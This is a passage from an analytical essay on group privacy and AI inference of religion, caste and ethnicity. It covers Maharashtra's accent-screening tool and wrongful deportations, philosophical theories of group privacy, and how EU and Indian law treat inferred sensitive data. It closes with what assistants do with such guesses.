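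Devendra Fadnavis, the state's chief minister, belongs to the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), the Hindu nationalist party that also governs India. In January 2026 he said that the tool was about 60% reliable after three months of work and would be "foolproof" within another six. He also promised to use AI to "identify and deport 100% Bangladeshis".

The government defends the tool as only a first screen. An official quoted by Gupta said the police would then check a person's nationality through documents. Supporters of the crackdown also argue that papers alone are not enough. In a debate reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Maha Govt. Plans Statewide Crackdown On Bangladeshi Infiltration*, the BJP politician Pravin Darekar alleged that many Bangladeshis obtain Indian identity documents through agents. A speech test would give the police another clue, which people could not buy from an agent.

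Press reports do not explain what the 60% figure measures. If the tool judges 60% of speakers correctly, whichever country they come from, it would wrongly flag four out of ten Bengali-speaking citizens who took the test. Where citizens are the large majority of those tested, they would also be most of the people flagged.

More work may not fix this, because some dialects are spoken on both sides of the border between India and Bangladesh. Bengali is the main language of Bangladesh and of the neighbouring Indian state of West Bengal, and the border between them dates only from 1947. Gorky Chakraborty of the Institute of Development Studies in Kolkata told Scroll that millions of people crossed into India after the partition of 1947 and the creation of Bangladesh in 1971, and that their communities kept their dialects. Indians in Assam's Barak Valley speak Sylheti, which is also the dialect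 of the Sylhet district in Bangladesh.

Babar Ali Mandal, a footwear maker who has lived in Mumbai since 1997, comes from a village 50 kilometres from the border. He told Scroll that people on both sides speak in much the same way. A tool that correctly detected the accent of his district still could not determine which side of the border he was born on.

The critics disagree about whether the tool would also single out Muslims. Adil Hossain, a political anthropologist at Azim Premji University, told Scroll that accent comes from geography and that Hindus and Muslims in the same area share a dialect. Maitra (2026), in *India Is Using AI to Police Identity and Expel Minorities*, argues that Bengali Muslims in India often use the same words as Bangladeshis, so the tool would in practice detect religion. Both may be right, because accent and vocabulary carry different information. A tool that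 scored word choice could flag a Muslim from Kolkata who calls water *pani*, as most Bangladeshis do, but pass a Hindu neighbour with the same accent, even though both are Indian citizens.

Maitra argues that human language experts make different errors, whereas one model makes the same mistake about every speaker of a given dialect. Someone misjudged by one officer may have better luck with the next, but a second test by the same software would probably give the same result. This is Maitra's answer to the possible defense that police already single out people for speaking Bengali, and the tool would at least apply one standard to everyone. Germany has used dialect recognition software in asylum cases since 2017. Several other EU countries and Turkey tested the technology and decided it was not mature enough to use.

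### Whether a first screen is only a first screen

In The Quint's *Can an Algorithm Decide Who Belongs?*, Avanti Deshpande and Jhanvi Anam of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, object that a first screen already determines who becomes a suspect. They add that nobody has explained how a person could challenge a wrong result. The government's defence therefore depends on the document check that follows. A false flag means an unpleasant afternoon for an innocent person if police accept valid papers, but it may decide the case if they don't.

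Several accounts from 2025, before the state announced the tool, suggest that police often did not accept people's documents. In *The borderlines of hatred*, published by People's Archive of Rural India, a worker from West Bengal says police picked him up at a tea stall near Mumbai. When he showed them his national identity card and tax card, they replied that such cards "can be bought for five rupees nowadays". 360info reports that police in Karnataka held a Bengali-speaking couple and their two-year-old son for nearly a year, even though the family had produced a voter card, life insurance certificates, vehicle registration papers and other documents.

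The allegation that migrants buy their papers therefore undermines the government's own safeguard. Some migrants may have bought theirs, but an officer who believes most papers were bought has no reason to trust them over a machine's result.

An incident in Ghaziabad, near Delhi, shows how much authority a supposed detection device can have. According to Scroll's *Ghaziabad police official threatens citizens with ‘device to identify Bangladeshis’, inquiry ordered*, a video showed an officer holding what looked like a smartphone against an old man's back and telling him that the machine had identified him as Bangladeshi. The man's family said they came from the Indian state of Bihar and showed identity documents, but the officers seemed unconvinced. The Ghaziabad police have ordered an inquiry.

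Fadnavis's six months ended in July 2026, and there appears to be no public confirmation that the speech tool is finished or that police use it. In April, *Citizenship at the Altar of Algorithms* (Iram and Hannan, 2026) described it as still in development and noted that the nature of its training data remained unclear. When Fadnavis opened new police facilities in Mumbai on 21 November, the announcement covered smart cards, tablets, a citizens' app and an AI system for managing investigations, according to IANS's *Maha CM Fadnavis inaugurates high-tech facilities for Brihanmumbai Police Commissionerate* (2026).

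Deportations from Maharashtra rose from 202 in 2024 to 2,376 in 2025, according to official figures reported by Deccan Chronicle. Free Press Journal's *Mumbai Deportation Drive Accelerates As 1,066 Bangladeshi Nationals Sent Back* (2026) reports that police in Mumbai alone deported 1,066 people in the first eight months of 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. Most of the increase came before the government announced the speech tool. The state had enough police and the will to use them, so it did not need AI to increase deportations, but a cheap test could let it screen many more people.

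Oxford Law Blogs (2026) reports that India's Election Commission reactivated an AI tool in West Bengal to look for "logical discrepancies" in voters' records, although the tool had been declared flawed in 2023. The stated aim was to detect illegal migrants. The tool's errors could fall mainly on one community even if it never inferred anyone's religion, because officials may spell some groups' names less consistently than others'.

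### When the label is wrong

India expelled more than 1,500 Muslims to Bangladesh between 7 May and 15 June 2025, according to Bangladesh's border guards. Human Rights Watch's *India: Hundreds of Muslims Unlawfully Expelled to Bangladesh* (2025) found that many of them were Indian citizens. The Indian government has had to take back dozens of people who proved their citizenship. It has not published its own count of expulsions, so nobody knows what share of those expelled were citizens.

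One of them was Nazimuddin Sheikh, a mason from West Bengal who had worked in Mumbai for five years. He told Human Rights Watch that police raided his home on 9 June, took his phone and tore up his identity documents. They flew him across the country with more than 100 other people, and border guards beat him and forced him into Bangladesh. Bangladeshi guards handed him back on 15 June. The false label "Bangladeshi" exposed him to the same beating and expulsion as a true one would have.

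Deportation can also be harder for someone wrongly labelled a foreigner. A Bangladeshi who is sent home may have relatives there, whereas Sheikh had to ask villagers to let him phone his family in India. Maleka Khatun, who is 67, has poor eyesight and can't walk unaided, was alone when guards pushed her across the border at about three in the morning. She was the only one of nine siblings whom the authorities had declared an irregular immigrant. Siblings usually have the same claim to citizenship by descent, so this result suggests that the procedure was responding to something other than nationality.

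Authorities in Ahmedabad, Gujarat, demolished more than 10,000 structures around Chandola Lake, including homes, businesses and mosques, saying that illegal Bangladeshi immigrants lived there, according to media reports cited by Human Rights Watch. Police detained 890 people in the operation, including 214 children. When officials treat an address as evidence, a classifier's accuracy about an individual resident does little to protect that person.

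Bengali-speaking migrant workers are a large group. According to 360info, about 2.2 million people from West Bengal work informally in other Indian states. A large group can still be in danger if the authorities can find enough of its members to fill buses and planes. These workers are exposed mainly because they are poor, live far from anyone who can vouch for them and can't easily change how they speak. Some migrants told 360info that their clothing also marked them out, especially the *lungi*, a cloth wrapped around the waist, though clothing is much easier to change than an accent.

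The outcome for victims depended largely on whether anyone with power took their side. At least seven workers expelled from Mumbai came back after the government of West Bengal confirmed their citizenship. But even a formal ruling gave limited protection. In Assam, a tribunal ruled in one man's favour in January 2024. After police detained him in May 2025, his family learned that a new order, made in his absence, had declared him an irregular immigrant.

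The Rohingya have no state government to speak for them, and being correctly identified as Rohingya puts them in danger. In May 2025, police came to a Delhi neighbourhood where Rohingya families had lived for years and asked them to come in for biometric verification. *India is forcibly deporting Muslims, including its own citizens, after Kashmir violence* (OPB, 2025) reports a resident's account that his parents and brother went with more than a dozen others and did not return. Four days later, his brother called from a number in Myanmar.

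The United Nations human rights office reported that Indian authorities took about 40 Rohingya refugees from Delhi to a naval ship and forced them, in life jackets, into the sea near Myanmar. Many of the refugees detained in Delhi held identity documents from the UN refugee agency. India's Supreme Court said there was no evidence for the story, while Human Rights Watch noted that the government had not denied it. These accounts do not establish whether the biometric data helped the police find or identify anyone. The police already knew where the families lived, and may have used the check mainly to bring them in.

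A more accurate speech tool would help some people and endanger others. If Maharashtra's software became foolproof, it would stop flagging citizens like Mandal and Sheikh. It would also find more Rohingya, whom the government could then send back to a country where they face persecution.

### Guesses made in passing

None of these cases began with an assistant guessing its own user's group. The Dutch register and the Rwandan cards recorded people's groups explicitly, the banned ChatGPT user wanted a document, and Maharashtra has set out to build a classifier. An assistant that infers the warehouse worker's religion while drafting a message about shifts makes a guess about one person, usually to help him, and has no list to add him to, whereas a classifier is run on many people and its results go to someone who intends to act on them.

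An assistant's inferences can still put a group in danger through the person who receives a message it writes. Building contractors in Maharashtra must give the police details of the workers on their sites, according to Deccan Chronicle. *Vanakkam Poorvottar* (Prabhasakshi, 2026) describes a website that the Indian government opened in October 2026, where members of the public can report suspicious settlement and demographic change. Suppose a Bengali-speaking labourer asks an assistant to write to a contractor about a job, and the assistant, to be helpful, adds that he would like time off for Eid and a bed near other men from his border district. He didn't need either detail to ask for work, and each gives the contractor a reason to mention him to the police.

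Stored guesses carry a different risk because they may still exist when the law or government changes. A note about someone's Friday lunchtimes is of little use to an official who would need a warrant to read it. But a government that could demand such notes in bulk could search them for everyone who fits a pattern. That search would turn millions of helpful remarks into a register of the group, even though nobody had set out to build one, as Dutch officials did in the 1930s.

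## Whether a group can have a claim to privacy, and what the law protects

If a government compiled a register of Muslims from millions of stored notes, each person on it could object to their own entry. Whether the community could also object as a group depends on what group privacy means. One view is that the group itself has an interest in keeping outsiders from identifying or profiling it. Another is that only its members have this interest, although they share it. The choice between these views affects who may complain and who, if anyone, may consent for the group.

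### Privacy as the freedom to confide

The American legal scholar Edward Bloustein gave an early account of group privacy in a 1970s essay, *Group Privacy: The Right to Huddle*. For Bloustein, group privacy protects the trust that people in families, congregations and unions place in one another to keep conversations inside the group. Without that trust, they could not make plans together or tell each other things they would not tell an outsider. Group privacy extends individual privacy, because the right belongs to the people who confide in each other.

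*NAACP v. Alabama*, a US Supreme Court case from 1958, shows how such a right can protect people. Alabama had demanded the local membership list of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. The court refused to enforce the demand, partly because members had lost their jobs and received threats after earlier disclosures. It also let the organisation claim the right on members' behalf, because claiming it in their own names would have revealed their membership.

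Bloustein's theory applies to some of what users share with an assistant. For example, a user who pastes in messages from a congregation's private chat group puts the other members' trust at risk. But most attribute inference breaks no confidence. The warehouse worker's brother told nobody anything, and a classifier run on surnames from an electoral roll uses names that anyone may look up.

### Floridi's shoal

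The philosopher Floridi (2014) argues in *Open Data, Data Protection, and Group Privacy* that a group itself can hold a right to privacy, much as a nation holds the right to self-determination.

Floridi argues that people who use large datasets are usually interested in types, such as people who attend a certain mosque, and seldom in tokens, meaning particular people such as Alice. A hostile user may not care who Alice is, as long as he can find people of her type. An anonymised dataset can therefore hide every person's identity and still show where to find the group. Floridi calls it a dangerous fallacy to think that protecting each member will automatically protect the group. He compares most of us to sardines, which have to be protected as a shoal because the net is meant to catch the shoal.

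The invented town supports the first half of this argument, since differential privacy hid each resident's record but left the minority neighbourhood plainly visible. The conclusion about who holds the right is harder to establish, because a duty to protect the group could be a duty to each of 2,000 people, who all have a reason to want the map kept secret. Floridi's own reason for protecting the group, that it is sometimes the only way to protect the individual, supports this reading. The comparison with nations is also imperfect, because a nation can exercise its right through a government or a referendum, and most ethnic or religious groups have no equivalent.

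Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot (2017), the editors of *Group Privacy*, describe the problem as whether one can move from "their" privacy to "its" privacy. In the book, Floridi defends the idea, and van der Sloot asks whether groups have a right to protect their interest in privacy under European human rights law, and whether they should. The editors acknowledge that their contributors disagree about what a group is. Some write about political collectives or ethnic groups, others about groupings that algorithms create. Some define a group by the harm that threatens its members, which is useful when people dispute who belongs to it.

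### Communities and the output of a classifier

Brent Mittelstadt, in *From Individual to Group Privacy in Big Data Analytics* (2017), distinguishes three kinds of group: ascriptive groups, defined by inherited or incidental traits; groups that people join on purpose; and ad hoc groups, which an algorithm assembles for someone else's use. An advertiser might pick out people who shop after midnight and compare cheap flights. These people have never met and do not know that anyone has grouped them, so they cannot organise or complain. Mittelstadt argues that even ad hoc groups have a claim to privacy, because a profile gives its members an identity they had no part in shaping.

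Members of ethnic groups, religious communities, castes and clans usually know that they belong and can often recognise one another. Many of these groups also have institutions, such as mosque committees, caste associations or councils of elders, that can warn people about a danger or hire a lawyer. Some official categories are exceptions. "Other Backward Class" covers many Indian communities that may share little besides their legal status, and people don't grow up thinking of themselves as "Uyghur-related", the label in the proposal that a banned ChatGPT user was drafting.

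A classifier aimed at a self-aware community also creates a group of the other kind, made up of everyone it flags. The classifier in the invented town flagged 4,640 people, of whom 2,940 did not belong to the minority. All 4,640 have a reason to want the list destroyed, but a committee from the community could claim to represent only the 1,700 who do belong. Mittelstadt's theory covers the other 2,940, but Bloustein's offers them little because they share no confidences with each other.

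In *Predictive Privacy* (2021), the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff argues that a violation occurs when someone predicts sensitive information about a person or group, without their knowledge or against their will, from data about many other people, and the prediction leads to decisions that affect anyone's wellbeing or freedom. He therefore doesn't have to decide what counts as a group. His definition covers a man called Paswan who has never used an assistant, and a neighbour whom the classifier flagged by mistake.

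The definition may be too broad. Read literally, it implies that a hospital would also do wrong if it used statistics from earlier patients to predict that an unconscious man had a hereditary disease, and treated him for it. But the definition is easier to apply to an assistant than a theory about information shared in confidence, because it defines the wrong in terms of a prediction and how people use it.

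### Borders, spokespeople and dissenters

Group claims are hard to administer when nobody can say exactly who belongs. A community may disagree about whether to count a convert, the child of a mixed marriage or a man who stopped praying years ago, and a company could hardly decide for it.

When the harm is exposure, though, the question of who belongs to the group often doesn't need settling. Whoever makes the list has already decided whom to include, and those people face the danger whether or not the community would count them as members. EU discrimination law has dealt with a similar case. A Bulgarian electricity company mounted its meters about six metres up in a mostly Roma district, too high for customers to read, but at normal height elsewhere. A shopkeeper complained, who worked in the district but was not Roma. In 2015 the EU's highest court held that the ban on ethnic discrimination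 could protect her too, because she suffered the same treatment as her Roma neighbours.

It is harder to say who may speak for a group. India's current census, due to finish in 2027, counts every caste for the first time since British rule. Many campaigners from disadvantaged castes wanted this count, which they expect to strengthen their case for a larger share of public jobs and university places. Others fear that it will harden caste divisions. A spokesperson who claimed or waived privacy for a whole caste would therefore overrule some of its members. If the right belongs to the members, as Bloustein held, nobody has to speak for all of them, but no member can consent for the others.

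Leaders can also turn a group's claim to privacy against its own members. A woman who publishes an account of forced marriage in her clan necessarily reveals something about her relatives, and if the clan held a right to privacy, its elders could accuse her of violating it. Bloustein's version has the same problem, because it requires members to keep each other's confidences. One answer is to let the group assert its claim only against outsiders with power over it, such as companies and governments, and leave members free to describe their own lives. Mühlhoff's definition has a similar effect, since the woman describes what happened to her and predicts nothing from other people's data.

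### Whether a fact about a population can breach privacy

Many privacy researchers doubt that group exposure is a privacy problem. If a model learns that people who avoid gelatine are more likely to be Muslim, it has learned a fact about the world that would be the same if any one person had stayed out of the training data.

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, explain why a stricter standard fails. The Dalenius desideratum, named after the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius, requires that a model reveal no more about the person to whom someone applies it than they would have known without it. As a formula, it requires:

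probability of the fact, given the model's output = probability of the fact without the model

In the invented town, 2% of residents belong to the minority, so someone who knows nothing else about a resident would put the probability that they belong to it at 2%. When a model recognises the cue from the earlier example, that probability rises to 37%. To meet the standard, the model would have to leave the probability at 2% whatever the resident had written, which would make it useless for this purpose. The same applies to any model that knows about Friday prayers.

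Shokri and colleagues give the example of a medical model that finds a strong correlation between people's visible features and a genetic disposition to some disease. The correlation holds for everyone in the population, including people whose data the model's creator never had. The creator cannot protect them in Dalenius's sense, because any accurate model would support the same inference. Shokri and colleagues therefore study the narrower question of how much a model reveals about the people in its training data beyond what it reveals about everyone else. They measure this by testing how accurately they can determine whether a record was in the training data. For models trained through a Google service on 10,000 shopping records, their attack had a median accuracy of 94%.

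An expert panel has since endorsed a similar limit for synthetic data, artificial records that imitate a real dataset. In *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*, Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025) had 13 specialists rate a series of statements over three rounds. The panel reached a stable consensus that revealing a sensitive attribute is a meaningful measure of disclosure only for people in the dataset. The statement they endorsed adds that penalising accurate predictions about anyone else, which it equates with group privacy, "requires a broader ethical framework". Under the study's rules, a stable consensus in favour means that the median rating was on the side of agreement and the middle half of the ratings lay within one point of each other on a five-point scale.

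The panel also agreed on comparing predictions about people in the data with a baseline for people outside it. Suppose a synthetic dataset lets a reader correctly guess the religion of 80% of the people in the original data and 78% of similar people who were not in it. The measured disclosure is the difference, two percentage points. This method therefore leaves out the 78% baseline, which is what endangers a religious minority.

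The panel's consensus carries weight on how to measure privacy. Pilgram and colleagues recruited specialists in privacy metrics and deliberately left out patients' representatives and members of ethics committees. They also state that releasing data can harm people who are not in it, and that disclosure metrics cannot measure this harm. The panel left the ethical question to others, so its agreement is not evidence that groups have no claim to privacy.

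### Learning a fact and using it

Dalenius's standard is impossible to meet, so nobody can keep general knowledge private, but that doesn't make every use of it acceptable. An assistant does nothing to the warehouse worker by knowing what *halal* means. If it uses that knowledge to draw a conclusion from his recipes and hints at the conclusion to his manager, it has passed on information about him, and contextual integrity gives a reason to object. Mühlhoff's definition makes a similar distinction, because a correlation leads to decisions only when someone applies it to a person.

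The map of the invented town is a harder case. "Forty percent of the people in this neighbourhood belong to the minority" is also a fact about a population, and it may name nobody. But a stranger who sees the map should raise their estimate of the chance that any given resident belongs to the minority from 2% to 40%. All 5,000 residents have lost a little privacy, including the 3,000 who don't belong to the minority.

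None of them could have prevented this by withdrawing their own record, which is a good reason to let people act together, or to let someone act for them, even if each person holds the right separately. Floridi's shoal analogy is a persuasive argument for a collective remedy, and it does not require the group itself to have rights.

### Inferred religion under the GDPR

European law gives the right to privacy to individuals. The GDPR protects identified or identifiable natural persons and does not apply to anonymous information. Floridi criticised the draft law's focus on individuals, which the final version kept.

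Within that limit, the protection is strong. Article 9 prohibits processing personal data "revealing racial or ethnic origin" or religious beliefs, among other things, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. It doesn't mention caste or clan. Caste might count as ethnic origin. A British appeal tribunal suggested this in 2014 about similar wording in discrimination law, but the EU's highest court does not appear to have ruled on the point.

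The Court of Justice of the EU decided in 2022 that Article 9 also covers data from which someone can work out a sensitive fact. The case, C-184/20, came from Lithuania, where the heads of publicly funded bodies had to declare their private interests and an ethics commission published most of the details online. The declarations named each person's spouse or partner, so a reader could usually deduce the person's sexual orientation even though it was not stated. The court held that publishing such data counts as processing sensitive data.

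The formal ruling concerned sexual orientation and publication on a public authority's website, but the reasoning applies more broadly. Article 9 refers to data "concerning" sexual orientation and data "revealing" ethnic origin or religion. The court thought that "revealing" naturally includes what a reader can deduce or find by cross-referencing, and it considered whether "concerning" might be narrower before deciding that it was not. Inferred ethnicity and religion therefore have at least as strong a basis in the text as inferred sexual orientation.

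The court observed that combining published details makes the intrusion more serious because it builds up a detailed picture of someone's private life. An assistant's persistent memory can build up a similar picture. The court also said that the commission could have written "spouse, cohabitee or partner" without the name. A reader could still have checked for conflicts of interest, and the declaration would have revealed much less. This resembles the message that lists the warehouse worker's shifts without mentioning sunset.

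In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the same court held that Article 9 applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company wanted it. So a neighbour wrongly labelled as a Muslim has the same protection as a Muslim. OpenAI promises its US users that it does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics, but that promise would not settle whether Article 9 applies in Europe, because the company's purpose makes no difference there. In 2024, in a case about customers who ordered medicines online, the court added that the data can be sensitive even if the medicines are only probably for the person ordering.

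A stored note that a user is never free at Friday lunchtime and avoids gelatine could well fall under Article 9 on this reasoning, although there appears to be no ruling about an assistant's memory. IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, a commentary published by a professional association for privacy specialists, raised the question of where this reasoning should stop after the Lithuanian ruling. A surname can reveal ethnicity and a delivery address can hint at religion, so a wide reading would turn almost every customer database into sensitive data. The court has not set a probability below which a hint no longer counts.

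### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws* reports that a leaked draft would have limited the special categories to data that directly reveals a sensitive characteristic. That wording would have removed special protection from a record of someone's halal orders, but not from a record stating that they are Muslim. The Commission dropped the change before publishing the proposal. Newman (2025) reports in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* that Anu Talus, who chairs the board of European data protection authorities, said she was "quite relieved".

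The published proposal instead adds an exception for developing and operating AI systems. Companies would have to take measures to avoid collecting sensitive data and remove any they found. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would have to keep the data from affecting the system's outputs or reaching third parties. That last requirement would come close to a legal duty of abstention, but it would cover only data the company had identified as sensitive, so a company that hadn't noticed what its notes about Friday lunchtimes implied might do nothing.

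The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the position keeps the current definition of personal data and allows sensitive data to be used in AI training with safeguards. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that companies could also train on ordinary personal data without consent if they had a legitimate interest, although people would keep a right to object.

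The campaign group noyb criticizes the Council's text in *AI* (2026), arguing that it would in effect presume this legitimate interest for any processing "in the context of AI", even of data about people who have never been customers of an AI company. The right to object, which the text's defenders can cite, does little against inferences that a model can draw from other people's data.

None of this is law yet, so Article 9 and the court's reading of it still stand. The Council and the European Parliament can't begin negotiating until Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027.

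### Voice and text under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans one form of attribute inference. The law firm Wiggin explains that the ban covers systems that sort people individually, using biometric data to work out their race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The Act's prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

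Biometric data results from the technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* counts a person's voice and way of typing as such characteristics. Under the separate ban on emotion recognition at work and in schools, the guidelines give the example of a system that infers emotions from how someone types, which uses biometric data, while a system that analyses the content of a text does not. The guidelines, which are not binding, apply the same broad definition of biometric data to biometric categorisation.

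Typed conversations with an assistant therefore fall outside the ban, even if the assistant infers a user's religion from every message. The ban could cover a system that infers a speaker's religion from the sound of their voice. It probably would not apply if an assistant first transcribed the speech and then inferred the speaker's religion from the words, even if the user said the same thing and the assistant reached the same conclusion.

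The ban has other gaps. The Act defines biometric categorisation systems by their purpose, which is to assign people to categories, so a general voice assistant that guesses someone's religion in passing may not qualify. The list of attributes includes race but not ethnic origin, caste, clan or nationality. Even if Maharashtra were in the EU, its speech tool might escape the ban because its declared target is nationality. The ban also exempts some categorisation of biometric data in law enforcement.

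In June 2026, the European Parliament approved amendments to the AI Act that its press release, *AI Act* (2026), describes as keeping the law's main provisions. One change would let companies process sensitive data to detect bias, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*. This could help minorities, because checking whether a model treats Dalits worse requires knowing which test subjects are Dalits, but someone then has to hold those labels.

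### India's law has no special category for caste

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has no separate category for sensitive data. A 2019 bill, which Parliament never passed, had one that included caste or tribe and religious belief. Under the 2023 Act, an inferred caste is personal data if it concerns an identifiable person, so a company that stores it has the same consent and security duties as it would for any other personal data.

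Under the Act, the sensitivity of data matters only in that the government may consider it when deciding which companies carry extra duties, such as regular audits. The Act also allows fines of up to 2.5 billion rupees, according to IDfy's *The DPDP Rules*.

Much of this has yet to take effect because, as Viswanath notes in *FAQs on the Digital Personal Data Protection Act and Rules*, the Act is in force only in part. The original timetable has most of the duties on companies starting in May 2027. PIB's official summary, *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025), nevertheless describes the government's notification of the detailed rules on 14 November 2025 as the Act's "full operationalisation".

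The Act does not cover personal data that someone has to publish by law, which probably includes the names on public electoral rolls. A court might still hold that the Act covers a religion or caste inferred from those names, since the rolls do not state it, but whoever made the inference could argue otherwise. The central government can also exempt state bodies on grounds such as security and public order, which a government would be likely to cite for a tool that looks for illegal migrants.

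### Who could complain

Suppose the invented town is in the EU and a company has compiled the list of 4,640 flagged residents. Anyone on it, including the 2,940 people the classifier wrongly flagged, could complain to a data protection authority or go to court. In practice, few would know about the list, and those who did would have to complain by name about a label they might want to keep quiet. The US Supreme Court recognised this problem in the NAACP case.

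Article 80 of the GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit body to act for them, and allows member states to let such bodies act without anyone's authorisation. The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted the second option in 2022, in case C-319/20, brought by a federation of German consumer organisations against Meta. It held that an association does not have to identify the people affected beforehand, and that naming "a category or group of persons" may be enough. The association also does not have to prove that anyone has suffered harm, as long as it claims that the processing is liable to affect the rights of identifiable people.

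This is the closest that EU data protection law comes to a group complaint, but it works only in countries whose national law allows such actions. The association must have public-interest aims and be active in data protection, so a mosque committee or a caste association might not qualify, even though it would know the community best. Without authorisation from the people affected, a qualifying association can ask a court to stop the processing, but Article 80 does not let it claim compensation for them.

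If the company publishes only the map, the GDPR would probably not apply to the published figure, because a figure of 40% for a neighbourhood of 5,000 identifies no one. It would apply to the company's earlier labelling of each resident, which an association or a data protection authority could challenge. But a third party who copied the map and never held the individual labels would have processed no personal data. The residents would have no complaint against them under the GDPR, although the map would be just as useful to someone planning an attack.

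If someone used the map to treat the neighbourhood worse, discrimination law might help. In *NH v Associazione Avvocatura per i diritti LGBTI* (2020), an Italian lawyer had said on the radio that he would not want to employ homosexual people at his firm. He was not recruiting at the time, and nobody could point to a rejected applicant. The Court of Justice of the EU held that EU law allows countries to let an association sue and obtain damages in such a case, even without an identifiable victim. The GDPR has no equivalent for a group that someone has exposed but not yet mistreated.

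India's 2023 Act gives the right to complain to the individual whose data is involved, who must first raise the matter with the company. The Act has no counterpart to Article 80 that would let an association act on its own initiative. But the central government or a state government can refer a suspected breach to the Data Protection Board, which can investigate and impose fines. West Bengal, which confirmed the citizenship of workers expelled from Mumbai, could in principle ask the board to investigate a company that had profiled Bengali speakers.

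Public interest litigation is the more promising route against the state. It lets people petition Indian courts on behalf of others who cannot easily do so themselves. The Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right in 2017, so a petitioner could argue that a tool like Maharashtra's violates that right. A Bengali-speaking labourer would not have to sign the complaint and risk attracting police attention.

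## What an assistant should infer, say, store and refuse

Complaints and lawsuits usually come after someone has inferred something about a group and used it. An assistant's developer can act earlier by deciding what the assistant does with a guess. The assistant can form a guess, use it to improve an answer, mention it to the user, store it or pass it on. It can also classify other people when a user asks. A single rule such as "never infer religion" would work badly because the same guess may be harmless in one of these acts and dangerous in another.

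### Forming a guess and using it to help

Developers can hardly stop an assistant from forming guesses about a user. A model trained on text about Ramadan will tend to connect it with a request to be home by sunset. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a developer trained a model to keep words like "Muslim" out of that reasoning, it might still act on the guess but leave no record of it. It seems safer to leave the reasoning alone, delete it after the model answers, and keep it out of memory.

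Acting on a guess can protect a user from serious harm. Suppose someone who takes insulin asks what to eat before dawn to last until evening. The assistant should warn that fasting can cause dangerously low blood sugar, and that a doctor may need to change the dose. If it kept quiet to avoid the subject of religion, the user could end up in hospital. Anyone who takes insulin needs the same warning before fasting, whatever their reason for the fast.

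A useful test is whether the answer would serve the user equally well if the guess were wrong. Marshmallow recipes often include vanilla extract, which contains alcohol. An assistant that suspects the warehouse worker is Muslim could suggest vanilla sugar instead, which would work just as well if the worker is actually vegetarian. Marking down a job applicant because of a guess about religion fails the test, and would be wrong even if the guess were correct. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, forbids such discrimination. In its example, the assistant must give the same proof the same score whether the student is called Mike or Maria.

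Ignoring every cue also introduces bias, because models tend to default to the majority's customs, as GPT-4 Turbo did in its stories about Indian weddings. An assistant planning a wedding can ask every user which traditions to include. Upper-caste Hindu users then have to answer one extra question, but Muslim or Dalit users no longer have to correct a plan made for someone else.

### What a blanket ban would cost

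Banning an assistant from discussing a user's caste, religion or other group membership would do the most harm to the people the ban was meant to protect. A Dalit student may need help applying for a scholarship that is reserved for Scheduled Castes and requires a caste certificate. A Sikh motorcyclist may want to know whether the law lets him ride in a turban instead of a helmet. Members of a majority seldom need to name their group to get a useful answer, so the ban would rarely affect them.

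People also ask about their own communities out of curiosity or pride. If a user expresses pride in their racial identity, OpenAI wants the assistant to respond warmly and ask what they celebrate about it. OpenAI also considers it a failure to refuse to give average scores on a US college admissions test by ethnicity. The assistant should be just as open with someone tracing a family surname, even though the answer may include which caste or clan has traditionally used the name.

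### Which inferences users accept

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) asked 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to judge what a model could infer about them. The researchers built a tool that generated inferences from each person's exported chats. Each participant picked six that stood out, and the tool added six that it rated as especially sensitive. One person received only eleven, so the total was 215.

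Participants rated their comfort at about 4 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5, and reported more curiosity than distress. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. They were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them. Comfort averaged 1.74 for the 23 inferences that were both intrusive and surprising, compared with 3.17 for the 12 that were intrusive but expected.

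Participants did not welcome every accurate inference. They rated 166 of the inferences as accurate, but saw little use in the system knowing 23 of these. One person objected to an inference about legal records and gender identity because the topic was sensitive "in the current political climate". Others objected because the tool had inferred facts about them from tasks they gave it. For instance, it inferred an interest in acting from a brainstorming session for a course, and attributed a detail in a pasted job description to the applicant.

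Comfort also depended heavily on who would use the inference, and for what:

| Average comfort (1 to 5) | AI platform, to improve conversations | Advertisers | Outside tools that act for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inferences | 3.75 | 2.58 | 2.34 |
| About interests | 4.17 | 2.89 | 2.61 |
| About relationships | 3.11 | 2.09 | 2.03 |

These answers support stricter rules for conveying an inference than for forming one. They are weaker evidence that people in danger would accept an assistant forming and storing inferences about them. The participants were mostly young and familiar with AI, and a Rohingya refugee in Delhi might feel differently about a company holding the same inference. Participants also judged only inferences drawn from their own chats. Some of these inferences were about relationships, but nobody asked the relatives and friends who appeared in them.

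### How well users foresee them

Users can protect themselves only if they know what their words reveal. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 240 adults in the United States could judge this. Each participant read four short artificial comments, each of which allowed a model to infer one of eight attributes, such as age, income or place of birth. Participants rated how likely it was that a model could infer each attribute.

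Participants recognised the right attribute 48% of the time. Random answers would have been right 40% of the time, because two of the five ratings counted as a yes. Participants spotted 67% of the comments that gave away a location, but only 21% of those that gave away an occupation. Frequent chatbot users did no better than others.

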